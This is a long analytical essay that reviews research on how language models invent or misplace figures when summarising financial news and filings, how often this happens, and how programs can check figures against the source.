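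In the test closest to financial news, models' memory of the true figures had almost no effect on their answers. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, took 99 questions about American company filings and changed every figure needed for the answers. They put the true values back as decoys, labelled as belonging to an earlier period, another unit or one segment of the business. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, still gave the answer that the altered text supported 99.5% of the time. This makes it unlikely that memory often overrides a clearly labelled figure when a model looks it up. But the models received short packets of facts, and Du and Tang did not test narrative writing.

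Memory may also cause errors without supplying the wrong figure itself. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions, then replaced the names and numbers with fictitious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate was about 1.8 times as high. Models therefore seem to handle familiar material better, but they rarely seem to fall back on the remembered value when they fail on unfamiliar material. Across the nine models tested, only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the original, real-world answer. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the names and numbers. News about a well-known company similarly mixes familiar names with new figures, though nobody seems to have tested whether summaries of it suffer in the same way.

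Sometimes the figure a model remembers is correct and the one in the source is wrong. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) gave models texts with a wrong founding year for a company. Among questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly without any text, the false year led it to a wrong answer in roughly 60% to 66% of cases, so it kept the right year in over a third. Keeping the right year is useful in fact-checking, but in a summary that year would count as a quantity hallucination because it isn't in the source.

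### Competing figures in one article

A model may confuse figures that an article gives for different periods or events. A results story, for example, may give revenue for this quarter, the last one and the same quarter a year ago. One of the faulty summaries that Zhao and colleagues printed was of an article about a new eruption of Mount Sinabung in Indonesia. The article mentioned that an eruption in 2014 had killed more than a dozen people, and it gave no other death toll. The summary reported at least 11 dead in the new eruption. The model seems to have carried over the 2014 toll and altered it.

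*Unable to Forget* (2025) isolates this kind of confusion. It gives a model a stream of updated values for up to 46 items and asks for the latest value of each, which should be easy to find because it is always the last one listed for that item. As *Learning to Forget* (2026) summarises the results, models systematically return outdated values, and telling them to ignore the old values helps only marginally. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it tested, earlier values disrupted the recall of later ones more than the reverse. Over 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, and fewer than 1% were invented. If the same holds for news, competing figures would mostly cause "right figure, wrong thing" and wrong-period errors.

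These tests are much harder than summarising a news story, which might give three values for revenue rather than dozens. Du and Tang used a more realistic amount of competing material, surrounding the needed facts with over 1,600 words from the same filing, and accuracy stayed at 99.8%. It dropped to 47% when the models instead read passages that a simple search program had picked from the filing's ordinary web page. This was partly because the search missed needed facts and partly because tables lost the structure that ties a number to its row and column. Keeping rows and cells intact raised accuracy to 59%.

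The labels around a figure therefore seem to matter more than the number of figures. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) reports similar failures on financial documents, in which a model finds the right table but reads the wrong row, or finds the right company but misses the period. Wording can also mislead a model. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), two small models copied a wrong number placed just before they had to answer an arithmetic problem 45% and 26% of the time when the number stood alone, but 77% and 85% when it came in a phrase like "actually it should be". These findings are good evidence that misread labels cause wrong answers about documents, but the evidence is weaker for short articles in plain prose, where each figure has its label in the same sentence.

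### Arithmetic and unit conversion

Shortening a text encourages a model to calculate, even though a summary doesn't require it. The model may turn "revenue rose to £2.6bn from £2.5bn" into "revenue rose 4%", add two quarterly figures to get a half-year total, or convert pounds to dollars for overseas readers. It can make an error in any of these calculations.

Studies of models answering financial questions disagree about how often arithmetic causes errors. *FinMMDocR* (2025) attributes only 5 of 100 failures to it and finds that misreading the document was the most common problem. *FinMMR* (2025) attributes 32 of 100 failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to numerical computation, but its category also covers rounding and "numerical hallucination", so the two counts aren't fully comparable. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) finds that models seldom extracted the wrong number but still made calculation errors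 even on easy problems, including mistakes with unit conversions, percentage formats and signs.

*FinChain* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini got the sign of a change wrong by subtracting in the wrong order and, in another problem, rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 without reason. Finance-Qwen, a finance model, lacked the number of shares needed to calculate a company's market value and wrote "Assume 500M shares". A calculator would not have prevented this error, because the model invented an input.

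*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) argues that wrong figures in financial summaries come mainly from weak grounding, meaning that the model's output isn't tied closely enough to the source, rather than from poor arithmetic. That may be right, but the evidence is only 50 calculation problems, on which a fine-tuned model came within 1% of the correct answer just 32% of the time. A model that misses two-thirds of such problems could easily get a growth rate wrong in a summary.

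These studies don't establish how often models calculate when they summarise news. Nearly all the test questions required a calculation, whereas a news story about company results usually states the growth rate already. Models have been shown to make arithmetic errors, but the share of wrong figures in news summaries that comes from such errors is unknown.

The cause of a wrong figure is also hard to identify afterwards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate failures of memory from failures of reasoning in 24 models in *PRISM*, but they class summarisation as a reasoning task in advance, so a bad summary counts as a reasoning error even if a remembered figure caused it. Bing's 5.9% operating margin for Gap could have come from a half-finished calculation or a miscopied digit, and the summary would look the same either way.

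## Does training on financial text make a model's figures more reliable?

In an experiment by Xiaodong Li and Peiwei Liu, fine-tuning a general model on financial text made its figures less reliable. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, published in September 2026, reports that the original model put invented sums of money in at most about 5% of its summaries, while the fine-tuned versions did so in more than 80%. This contradicts the common assumption that such fine-tuning makes a model more reliable as well as more fluent. Comparing summaries before and after a change in training is also a better way to find causes than inspecting mistakes afterwards. None of the texts were news stories, but this is the closest study to the subject because it tested financial summarisation.

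### The experiment

Li and Liu made two main versions of a base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small general model from late 2023. They trained the "language version" on about 1,000 synthetic examples built from public financial texts. The tasks were to summarise a passage or list its key points or risks. They trained the "numeracy version" on similar material plus 500 questions about accounting concepts and 2,000 calculations, such as margins and growth rates.

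All three models then summarised the same 240 short texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from 10-Ks, the annual reports that American listed companies file with their regulator. Half of the texts in each group contained no absolute amounts, though some of these had percentages. If a summary of one of these texts includes a sum of money, the model must have invented it.

The study sorts unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

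- **Overt:** an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find these by searching for currency signs next to numbers.
- **Covert-explicit:** a large number without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to extract the number and look for it in the source.
- **Covert-implicit:** a claim about quantity that gives no amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Checking it requires some grasp of meaning. Unsupported percentages also go here.

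An invented growth rate is a quantity hallucination, but "stable debt levels" isn't, because it contains no figure. The table gives the share of summaries that the study's program flagged at each level.

| Model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Language version | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Numeracy version | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

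The last column is misleading. Most of the base model's 17.9% were accurate paraphrases, such as "remained stable", that the program wrongly flagged.

The contrast is clearest on the 80 synthetic texts without amounts. The base model never included a sum of money in its summaries, while both fine-tuned versions included one in every summary.

Fine-tuning improved performance on other tasks. On an automatic five-point quality scale, the language version's score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for lists of key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for lists of risks. Its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, mainly because of invented figures. There were only ten examples of each task, but the pattern fits the paper's explanation that the model had learned what a financial summary usually contains and included it whether or not it was in the source.

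### The same amounts in unrelated summaries

One test text was an excerpt from a filing by the chipmaker Nvidia that gave a 142% rise in data-centre revenue but no sums of money. The base model's summary kept the 142%. The numeracy version's summary gave company revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 11%, operating cash flow of USD 1011 million, and a 14% rise in data-centre revenue to USD 1.1 billion. None of these figures is in the excerpt. The amounts also don't fit together well, since few companies turn 78% of their revenue into operating cash flow.

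The same amounts turned up in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the numeracy version's summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of the language version's. The base model never produced either. Li and Liu call this *template injection*, meaning the model inserts memorised amounts regardless of the input.

The repetition is striking, but the evidence doesn't quite support the word "memorised". The authors did not trace the amounts to particular training examples, and they accept that their account describes the pattern without explaining it. Some of the recurring amounts (1011, 1033, 1038 and 1111 million) look as much like variations on a pattern as like remembered values.

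Their most common template, "operating cash flow of USD", is also only the start of a sentence, and a model can finish it correctly. All 80 summaries that the language version wrote of synthetic texts with amounts contained a listed template, but only 47 contained an invented currency amount. The language version seems to have learned stock sentences, which it filled sometimes with figures from the source and sometimes with invented ones.

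The invented figures may come from the fine-tuning examples. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's hallucinated answers tend to mirror the responses in examples that went beyond its knowledge. If some of the training summaries contained amounts that were missing from their source texts, the model would have learned to add amounts of its own, as models trained on XSum probably did. Li and Liu do not seem to report whether the source texts supported every figure in their training summaries. If many figures lacked support, the experiment shows the risk of training on badly matched pairs, and financial text itself may be harmless. Their code is public, so someone could check.

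### Being able to calculate and knowing when to give no figure

Li and Liu distinguish *numerical competence*, the ability to calculate correctly, from *numerical discipline*, the tendency to give no amount when the source provides none. They argue that fine-tuning can improve competence while destroying discipline, and call the difference the "restraint gap".

The distinction is useful because a model that can correctly calculate 8.2% of £2.6bn may still invent a profit figure when the article gives neither the margin nor the revenue. However, the evidence that calculation training makes this worse is weaker than the paper suggests.

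The 32% score on calculation problems mentioned earlier, against 0% for the base model, came from a separate version trained only on calculations. That version did not take the summarisation test, and the paper gives no calculation score for the numeracy version, only a rating of "high". So the study does not show that any one model got better at arithmetic and worse at restraint. The base model's 0% may also understate its ability, because the instructions allowed it to give only a final number, without working.

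Overall, the numeracy version invented currency amounts more often than the language version (90.8% against 82.5%). Splitting the results by type of text gives a different picture:

| Test texts | Language version | Numeracy version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Company filings, no amounts | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 47 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
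| Company filings, with amounts | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

The whole increase comes from synthetic texts with amounts. On real filings, the program flagged 62 of the numeracy version's 80 summaries, fewer than the language version's 72. The numeracy version also did slightly better on texts without amounts, the study's test of discipline, where it refrained from inventing figures 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the language version. Both rates are very poor, but these results don't support the claim that calculation training generally makes invention worse.

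The numeracy version also had three and a half times as much training material, so Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 financial-language examples and no calculations. The control invented currency amounts in 64.6% of summaries. At first sight, more language training reduces invention, and calculation training increases it by 26.2 percentage points.

However, the control also had a fault. On all 27 synthetic texts the authors inspected, it repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room to invent anything. They therefore caution against taking the 64.6% as evidence that the control is less prone to invention. They also say the 26.2-point difference is unaffected, but that can't be right, because the difference was calculated from the 64.6%.

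Research on mathematics gives better support for separating the two abilities. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They found that this training could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by 80% or more. After training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined only 2% of the unanswerable maths problems in the researchers' own test. When they replaced a tenth of its training problems with unanswerable ones, it declined 90%, but its accuracy on ordinary maths tests fell by up to seven percentage points.

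This suggests that the harm comes from training only on questions that have answers, rather than from learning to calculate. Li and Liu's calculation examples also never showed the model when to withhold a number. But solving a maths problem is quite different from summarising a company report, and nobody seems to have tried the same remedy on financial summaries.

### How far to trust the 5% and the 90%

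The paper reports some of its numbers carelessly. The abstract gives the numeracy version's rate of overt inventions as 98%, but the tables give 90.8%. The 98% may be left over from an earlier draft, because an appendix compares the results with "original findings" from a smaller set of synthetic texts. The base model's rate is 5.4% in one table and 5.8% in another, while a third lists 15 of 240 summaries, or 6.3%. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the gap of more than 75 percentage points between the two models.

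The program that counted invented figures also made mistakes. It flagged 15 of the base model's 240 summaries, but 14 of those were of filings that contained amounts, and Li and Liu report that the model had copied those amounts correctly. If so, the base model invented a currency amount in at most one summary.

Two people also checked a sample by hand. Where they agreed with each other, the program missed 1 of 88 overt inventions and wrongly flagged 7 of 54 clean summaries, 6 of which the base model had written. These errors mostly made the base model look worse than it was, so the true gap between the models is probably wider than the published one.

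The covert-explicit column is much less reliable, because the program missed 34 of the 73 cases that both people marked. On texts without amounts, the program reported no such cases for either fine-tuned version, even though an invented "USD 3.3 billion" contains "3.3 billion".

The bigger doubt is whether the result carries over to other models. The base model is small and nearly three years old, and the fine-tuning took a few hours on a single graphics card. The test texts were also short. The synthetic ones with amounts were small tables with a median length of 38 tokens, and the rest had a median of 87, far less than a typical news story. Each version seems to have been trained only once, so part of the difference between the two fine-tuned versions may be chance. The study is strong evidence that brief fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to invent figures, but it can't show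 that financial fine-tuning usually does.

### Larger and commercial finance models

The best comparison comes from Dragon LLM, a company that sells finance models. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) describe how the company fine-tuned general models on about two million examples, just over half of them financial. They tested three of the fine-tuned models, with 12, 32 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), against the original models. The models answered questions from financial documents, and another language model judged what share of the claims in each answer the document supported.

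| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion | 87% | 82% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 85% | 85% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 90% | 84% |

A second set of tests, with different judges, also showed small falls, of one to four percentage points. Li and Liu found a fall too, but a much larger one.

Even the small fall may not be real. Caillaut and colleagues describe a question about a company's 2023 cash flow, based on a document that listed two amounts, $5,641 and $9,108, without their years. The finance model answered "$5,641", which matched the reference answer, but the judge scored it 20%. The original model gave $9,108 in a full sentence and scored 100%. The company behind the finance model had trained its models to answer briefly and suspects that the judge penalised them for it. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the example supports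 it.

Several differences could account for the milder result. Dragon LLM used far more training data, and nearly half of it was non-financial, partly to preserve the models' general abilities. The data also included about 162,000 examples of working from retrieved documents, intended to reduce hallucination. The models were larger and newer, and they were answering questions rather than summarising. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. The training data seem the most likely reason, because in the mathematics experiment, making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable quickly restored the model's tendency to decline such problems.

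Independent tests of finance models give mixed results, and they generally don't test the same models before fine-tuning, so they can't isolate its effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FinTrust*, removed the relevant numbers from 1,000 financial questions and the accompanying documents, so the right response was to give no figure. Three finance models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, gave one anyway in 25% to 31% of cases. Eight general models did so in 18% to 39% of cases, so the finance models were not unusually likely or unlikely to invent a figure.

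Finance models can differ widely. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed essential information from exam-style finance questions and made "none of the above" the correct choice. On the English questions, the older FinGPT-7B chose it 3.5% of the time and the newer Fin-R1-7B 84.5%, while five general models chose it between 57% and 72% of the time. But Fin-R1-7B correctly explained what was missing in only 42.5% of cases. Another finance model, XuanYuan3-70B, chose the right option just as often but gave the right explanation only 8.4% of the time. It may have been choosing "none of the above" as a safe guess, an option that a model writing a summary doesn't have.

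The most favourable result for a finance model is in *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025). When the document was missing or irrelevant, Palmyra-Fin gave an acceptable refusal 80% of the time, the highest rate of the 24 models tested. A general model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 79%. The software company Writer made both Palmyra-Fin and the test. Palmyra-Fin scored 83% on questions but only 65% on longer writing tasks, such as blog posts, and every other model also did worse on writing. Tests based on questions may therefore make finance models look safer than they would be as summarisers.

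### New facts and old base models

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) finds that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate steadily more as they learn more of them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) links the problem to weaker attention to the key names in a question, and finds that adding a little familiar material late in training largely restores that attention.

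Both studies are about factual knowledge rather than copying from a source. If their findings also apply to summaries, a developer who only wants a financial style should avoid teaching the model new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that freezing some of a model's parameters during fine-tuning does this, reducing hallucinations without hurting task performance.

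A newer general model may be a better choice than one trained on financial text. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents, using a score that falls when a model misses errors or raises false alarms. The finance model DianJin-R1-7B scored 15.8%, against 9.9% for the general model it was built on. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40.0% without financial fine-tuning. Its gain over the older general model was about five times the gain from financial training, though the test measured how well models find errors, not how well they avoid making them.

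## How often do current models get figures wrong?

Nobody seems to have measured how often current models get figures wrong when they summarise financial news. The closest published rates range from about 3% to 75%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

Some studies count wrong figures, while others count summaries or answers with at least one fault. A fault may be a numerical error, any unsupported statement, or missing context. For example, Bloomberg's 99% is a rate per summary and covers faults of every kind. Li and Liu's rate of over 80% after fine-tuning is the share of summaries in which a program flagged a sum of money as invented. The input also varies, from one short article to several articles or a company report of 17,000 words.

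### From wrong figures to faulty summaries

Suppose a model gets 1% of its figures wrong, and each summary has five sentences with two figures in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten figures are right is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. So 9.6% of summaries and about 2% of sentences contain at least one wrong figure. The model's developers could truthfully call it 99%, 98% or 90% accurate, depending on whether they count figures, sentences or summaries. In general, if a share *p* of figures is wrong and each summary has *n* figures, the share of faulty summaries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

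Errors may not be independent, though. Company reports often state above a table that the amounts are in thousands, and a model that overlooks the note could get every amount wrong. If all errors clustered like this, only 1% of summaries would be faulty, each with ten wrong figures. The 9.6% is close to the maximum for this error rate, which is 10% and would occur if no summary had more than one wrong figure.

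### Figures in summaries of company reports

*Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct count of wrong figures. It is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. The models summarised managers' discussions of the year's results from 1,000 American annual reports.

Cao and colleagues sorted the figures in the summaries by where they appeared in the report. Of the figures in Claude 2.1's summaries, 41% appeared only in the report's text, 8% only in its tables and 27% in both. The remaining 24% did not appear in the report, but most such figures seem to have been legitimate. In summaries by the earlier Claude 2.0, 86% of them came from simple operations such as rounding or calculating a difference or a growth rate.

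To find the real errors, the lead author manually checked the figures in summaries of 20 randomly chosen reports. A "context mismatch" in the table is a "right figure, wrong thing" error. The last row gives estimates, calculated by applying the formula above to each model's error rate and average number of figures.

| | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
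| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| **All wrong figures, as reported** | **6.48%** | **3.97%** | **5.74%** |
| Average figures per summary | 11.1 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Summaries with a wrong figure (estimate) | 52% | 37% | 29% |

GPT-4 got a larger share of its figures wrong than Claude 2.1 did, but it probably wrote fewer faulty summaries because it used half as many figures. GPT-3.5 gave no figures in 831 of its 1,000 summaries, which avoided numerical errors but made those summaries of little use to an investor.

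Context mismatches were the most common error for all three models. Invented figures were rarer. In one case, Claude gave a company's net income as $39 million, up from $33 million, but the report contained no basis for either amount. In an arithmetic error, a summary listed $600 million of unsecured term loans when the report had two, of $300 million and $250 million.

The sample was small. The percentages fit 16 wrong figures out of 247 for Claude 2.0, 10 out of 252 for Claude 2.1 and 7 out of 122 for GPT-4. With so few errors, Claude 2.1's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. For two of the models, the error types don't add up to the reported totals. Claude 2.0's come to 4.85% and GPT-4's to 4.92%, which suggests that the breakdown is missing four of Claude 2.0's errors and one of GPT-4's.

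One of the printed examples is also doubtful. A summary put marketplace subscription revenue at 89% of a company's 2018 revenue, and the study classifies this as a context mismatch. But the passage it quotes from the report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so the summary looks correct. Mistakes like this would make the published rates too high. But the count leaves out dates, so it would miss an error like the wrong tariff date in Bloomberg's summary.

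### Summaries of several documents

A market round-up may draw on a dozen stories. *From Single to Multi* (Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on summarising what a set of news articles or conversations contained on a particular topic. On average, up to 75% of the content of a summary was hallucinated, the highest rate in this area, and hallucinations were more common towards the end.

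Belém and colleagues had people examine more than 700 of the models' points and found that most of the errors came from ignoring the instructions or being too generic. A line such as "companies reported mixed results" might fail for vagueness without containing any figure, so the 75% can't serve as an estimate of invented facts or wrong figures.

They also found that when the documents had nothing on the requested topic, GPT-3.5-turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time. This is the more worrying result for financial news, because someone who asked for the profit forecasts in a set of articles that gave none might well have received some anyway. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at declining.

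### Leaderboards for summaries of a supplied text

The best-known regular comparison of newer models comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations. It asks each model to summarize articles concisely, using only the information in them. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

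In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 harder ones, in categories that include business, finance and stocks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest failure rate, at 3.3%. Several stronger models did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed more than 10% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro failed 13.6% of the time.

These rates cover errors of any kind and don't show whether the fault was a wrong figure or a wrong name. They may also be too high for short news stories. About half the articles are complex texts, such as technical manuals, and some run to 32,000 tokens. The instructions let a summary be up to a fifth as long as the article, so the longest could exceed 6,000 tokens, which leaves far more room for error than three bullet points. Vectara found higher failure rates for longer and more complex articles.

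The instructions also tell the model not to infer anything. A summary of our food company that gave its operating profit as "about £213m" would break this rule, even though the calculation is correct. More capable models may infer more, which could help explain their poor results, but this is only a guess.

GPT-4.1's measured hallucination rate varies about sixfold with the choice of articles and detector. It was 2.0% on Vectara's original articles and 5.6% on the new ones. With FaithJudge, a different checker whose prompt includes annotated examples, it was 11.94%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The poster also gives rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara staff, examines problems with the company's own detector-based ranking. Readers can reasonably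 use a leaderboard to compare models, but its percentages don't carry over to other texts or checkers.

### AI assistants answering news questions

The most widely quoted rates for news come from two studies of AI assistants. In the earlier one, published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It opened its website to them for the test and asked them to use its articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them.

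The study also found that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced wrong statements, numbers or dates (Advanced Television's *Study*, 2025). Because that share includes other factual errors, the reviewers found a wrong figure in at most 19% of those answers, and probably far fewer. Only one of the errors that Owen lists is clearly a wrong figure, the date Perplexity gave for the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley.

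The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, followed this with a much larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of the same four assistants produced in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common was poor sourcing (31%), such as citing a page that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%.

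Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged 34%. Among answers rated by the BBC alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies.

The EBU gives no separate rate for wrong figures, but its results for individual questions give some indication. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Both questions ask for a single number, but the death toll kept changing, and an assistant could easily find an old one. Assistants also did badly on questions about American tariffs, which involve both detailed figures and fast-moving news.

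Neither study tested models on summarising an article supplied to them. An assistant first has to find suitable articles and decide which are up to date, and it can fail at either step. Summarising one supplied article is easier, so I would not use the 19% or the 45% to estimate how often summaries of financial news go wrong.

### Results from 2026

Most newer studies of financial summaries don't measure how often figures are wrong. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini condense quarterly filings and earnings calls from large American companies to about 4% or 5% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each company's outlook was good, neutral or bad, once from the original and once from the summary. The summary changed the judgment for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Some of this was noise, since rereading the original also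 changed the judgment for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls.

These are not error rates, because a summary can change a verdict without containing a wrong figure. Context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back into summaries that had changed a verdict, 37% of the verdicts returned to the original, compared with 16% to 19% when they added other facts. A summary of our food company that reported the 4% rise in revenue but left out the fall in margin could mislead an investor in the same way, even though every figure in it was right.

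*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the bank BNY, contains the test material closest to the problem. The researchers had a language model generate financial passages full of similar company names and similar figures, to see whether models, including GPT-5.4, would mix them up when summarising. But the study was designed to compare methods of detecting hallucinations, so its main results show how well the detectors worked, not how often each model got a figure wrong.

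Other financial benchmarks count numerical errors separately, but they test different tasks. Jiang and colleagues use categories for errors in precision, units, time periods and calculations. These categories would suit news summaries well, but the study applies them to answers about company filings. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors already in a financial statement. No current benchmark appears to isolate wrong figures in summaries of financial news.

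Tests of how accurately models look up figures give a wide range of results. *FinVerBench* cites a 2025 study, FAITH, in which top models got 95.6% of simple lookups right but almost none of the calculations with several variables. In Du and Tang's tests, described earlier, accuracy was 99.8% even with more than 1,600 words of surrounding text. If each figure in a summary were as reliable as one of these lookups, a summary with ten figures would have a 36% chance of containing an error at 95.6% accuracy and a 2% chance at 99.8%. For a good current model summarising a short article with clearly labelled figures, I expect the chance to be much closer to 2%, but nobody seems to have tested this.

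Confirming an error rate as low as 0.2% would take a larger sample than the one Cao and colleagues used. If a model gets 0.2% of its figures wrong, a sample of 252 figures has a 60% chance of containing no errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, researchers would need to find no errors in about 1,500 figures, or 150 summaries with ten figures each.

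## How far can a program get by matching figures against the source?

Cao and colleagues found wrong figures by having one person check summaries against company reports, which is too slow for a publisher with thousands of articles a day. A program can do part of this work quickly by looking up each figure in the source. This works well for catching invented numbers and wrong magnitudes, but less well when a correct figure isn't stated in the source, or when the source gives the figure for something else.

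### The procedure

A full check has five steps:

1. Find every figure in the summary and the source, including those written as words, such as "a dozen".
2. Put each figure into a standard form, so that "£2.6bn" and "2,600 million pounds" become the same number.
3. Attach the unit or currency, the period and the subject, meaning the thing that the figure measures.
4. Search the source for a figure that agrees on all of these.
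5. Flag every figure in the summary that has no match.

The table applies this to the six faulty lines about the invented food company. Each row adds one more comparison.

| What the program compares | Faulty lines it newly catches |
|---|---|
| Value only | 1,500 jobs; savings of £450m; a margin that "fell 0.3%" |
| Value and unit or currency | Revenue of $2.6bn |
| Also the period | "Full-year revenue" of £2.6bn |
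| Also the subject | "The job cuts will cost £45m" |

The program flags the incorrect "fell 0.3%" only because 0.3 isn't in the source, so it would also flag the correct "fell 0.3 percentage points". If it accepts figures obtained by subtracting one source figure from another, it must treat percentages and percentage points as different units, or both versions will pass.

Putting figures into a standard form mainly prevents false alarms. *NumHG* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 27,746 general news headlines with one number each, and annotators recorded how each number followed from the article. They could copy 65% of the numbers directly from the article. Another 17% appeared there as words, 8% had a different format, 3% needed rounding and 5% needed arithmetic. Professional journalists wrote the headlines, so most of the numbers were presumably right, but a program that searched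 for the exact digits would have flagged 35% of them. Handling words and formats would cut this to about 9%, and handling rounding to about 6%. Stories about company results probably need more arithmetic than general news headlines do.

The hardest step is linking each figure to what it measures. *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this by analysing a sentence's grammar, using 61 rules and a dictionary of 531 units. If a sentence reports that Germany's DAX share index fell 0.4% while France's CAC 40 "gained 0.1", the program identifies 0.1 as a percentage rise in the CAC 40.

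CQE, a program that extracts figures from text, was tested on 590 news sentences using the F1 score, which falls both when a program misses figures and when it reports false ones. Out of 100, it scored 92.0 for finding values and 85.6 for finding values with their units. For identifying the subject of each figure, it scored 76.1 when partly correct answers counted and 57.0 when only exact answers did. Quantulum3, an older free program, scored 47.2 for values with units. CQE discards dates before it extracts figures, so a checker built on it would need another way to identify the period each figure covers.

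A checker has to read both the source and the summary. If 76.1 is treated as a success rate and errors are independent, CQE would get the subject at least partly right in both texts only 58% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because the program will often make the same mistake in both texts when the summary keeps the article's wording, and the figures will still match. Current language models may also identify subjects better than a rule-based program from 2023. But even the two people who labelled the test sentences agreed on every element in only 62% of cases.

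Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested a simple matching program on 1,500 sentence pairs based on scientific papers. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 for errors of tenfold or more, 0.55 for wrong units and zero for "relation errors", a category that covers values attached to the wrong thing, reversed comparisons and smaller numerical changes, such as 24 hours becoming 48. Part of the zero may reflect how the program labelled errors, since any exact comparison would detect a change from 24 to 48. A fuller version with rules for comparisons scored 0.36 on the same category.

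### When the right figure describes the wrong thing

A program that ignores what a figure refers to will accept a number from the source even when the summary applies it to the wrong thing. One of the articles in *NumHG* is about a man's disappearance from Larrimah, an Australian town of 11 people. All 11 were under investigation, but the article named only three top suspects. Two models wrote headlines that described all 11 as the top suspects. The number appears in both the article and the journalist's headline, so a search for "11" would not catch the error.

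Financial documents often repeat the same number, which makes this failure more likely. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a filing in which a technology share index stands at $191 in both 2010 and 2011. If a summary gave the 2011 value as the 2010 value, even a reader who looked it up might not notice.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions about company reports and cite the table cell or text behind each number. In 27 of 192 attempts, the final answer was right but the citations did not support it. The numbers needed for the answer were elsewhere in the excerpt, so a search of the whole text could have found them. Checking that each number appeared at the exact place cited caught all 27. A summariser that cites the location of each figure is therefore much easier to check. But the number still matched when the researchers moved a citation to another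 cell with the same number, even if that cell was for the wrong year.

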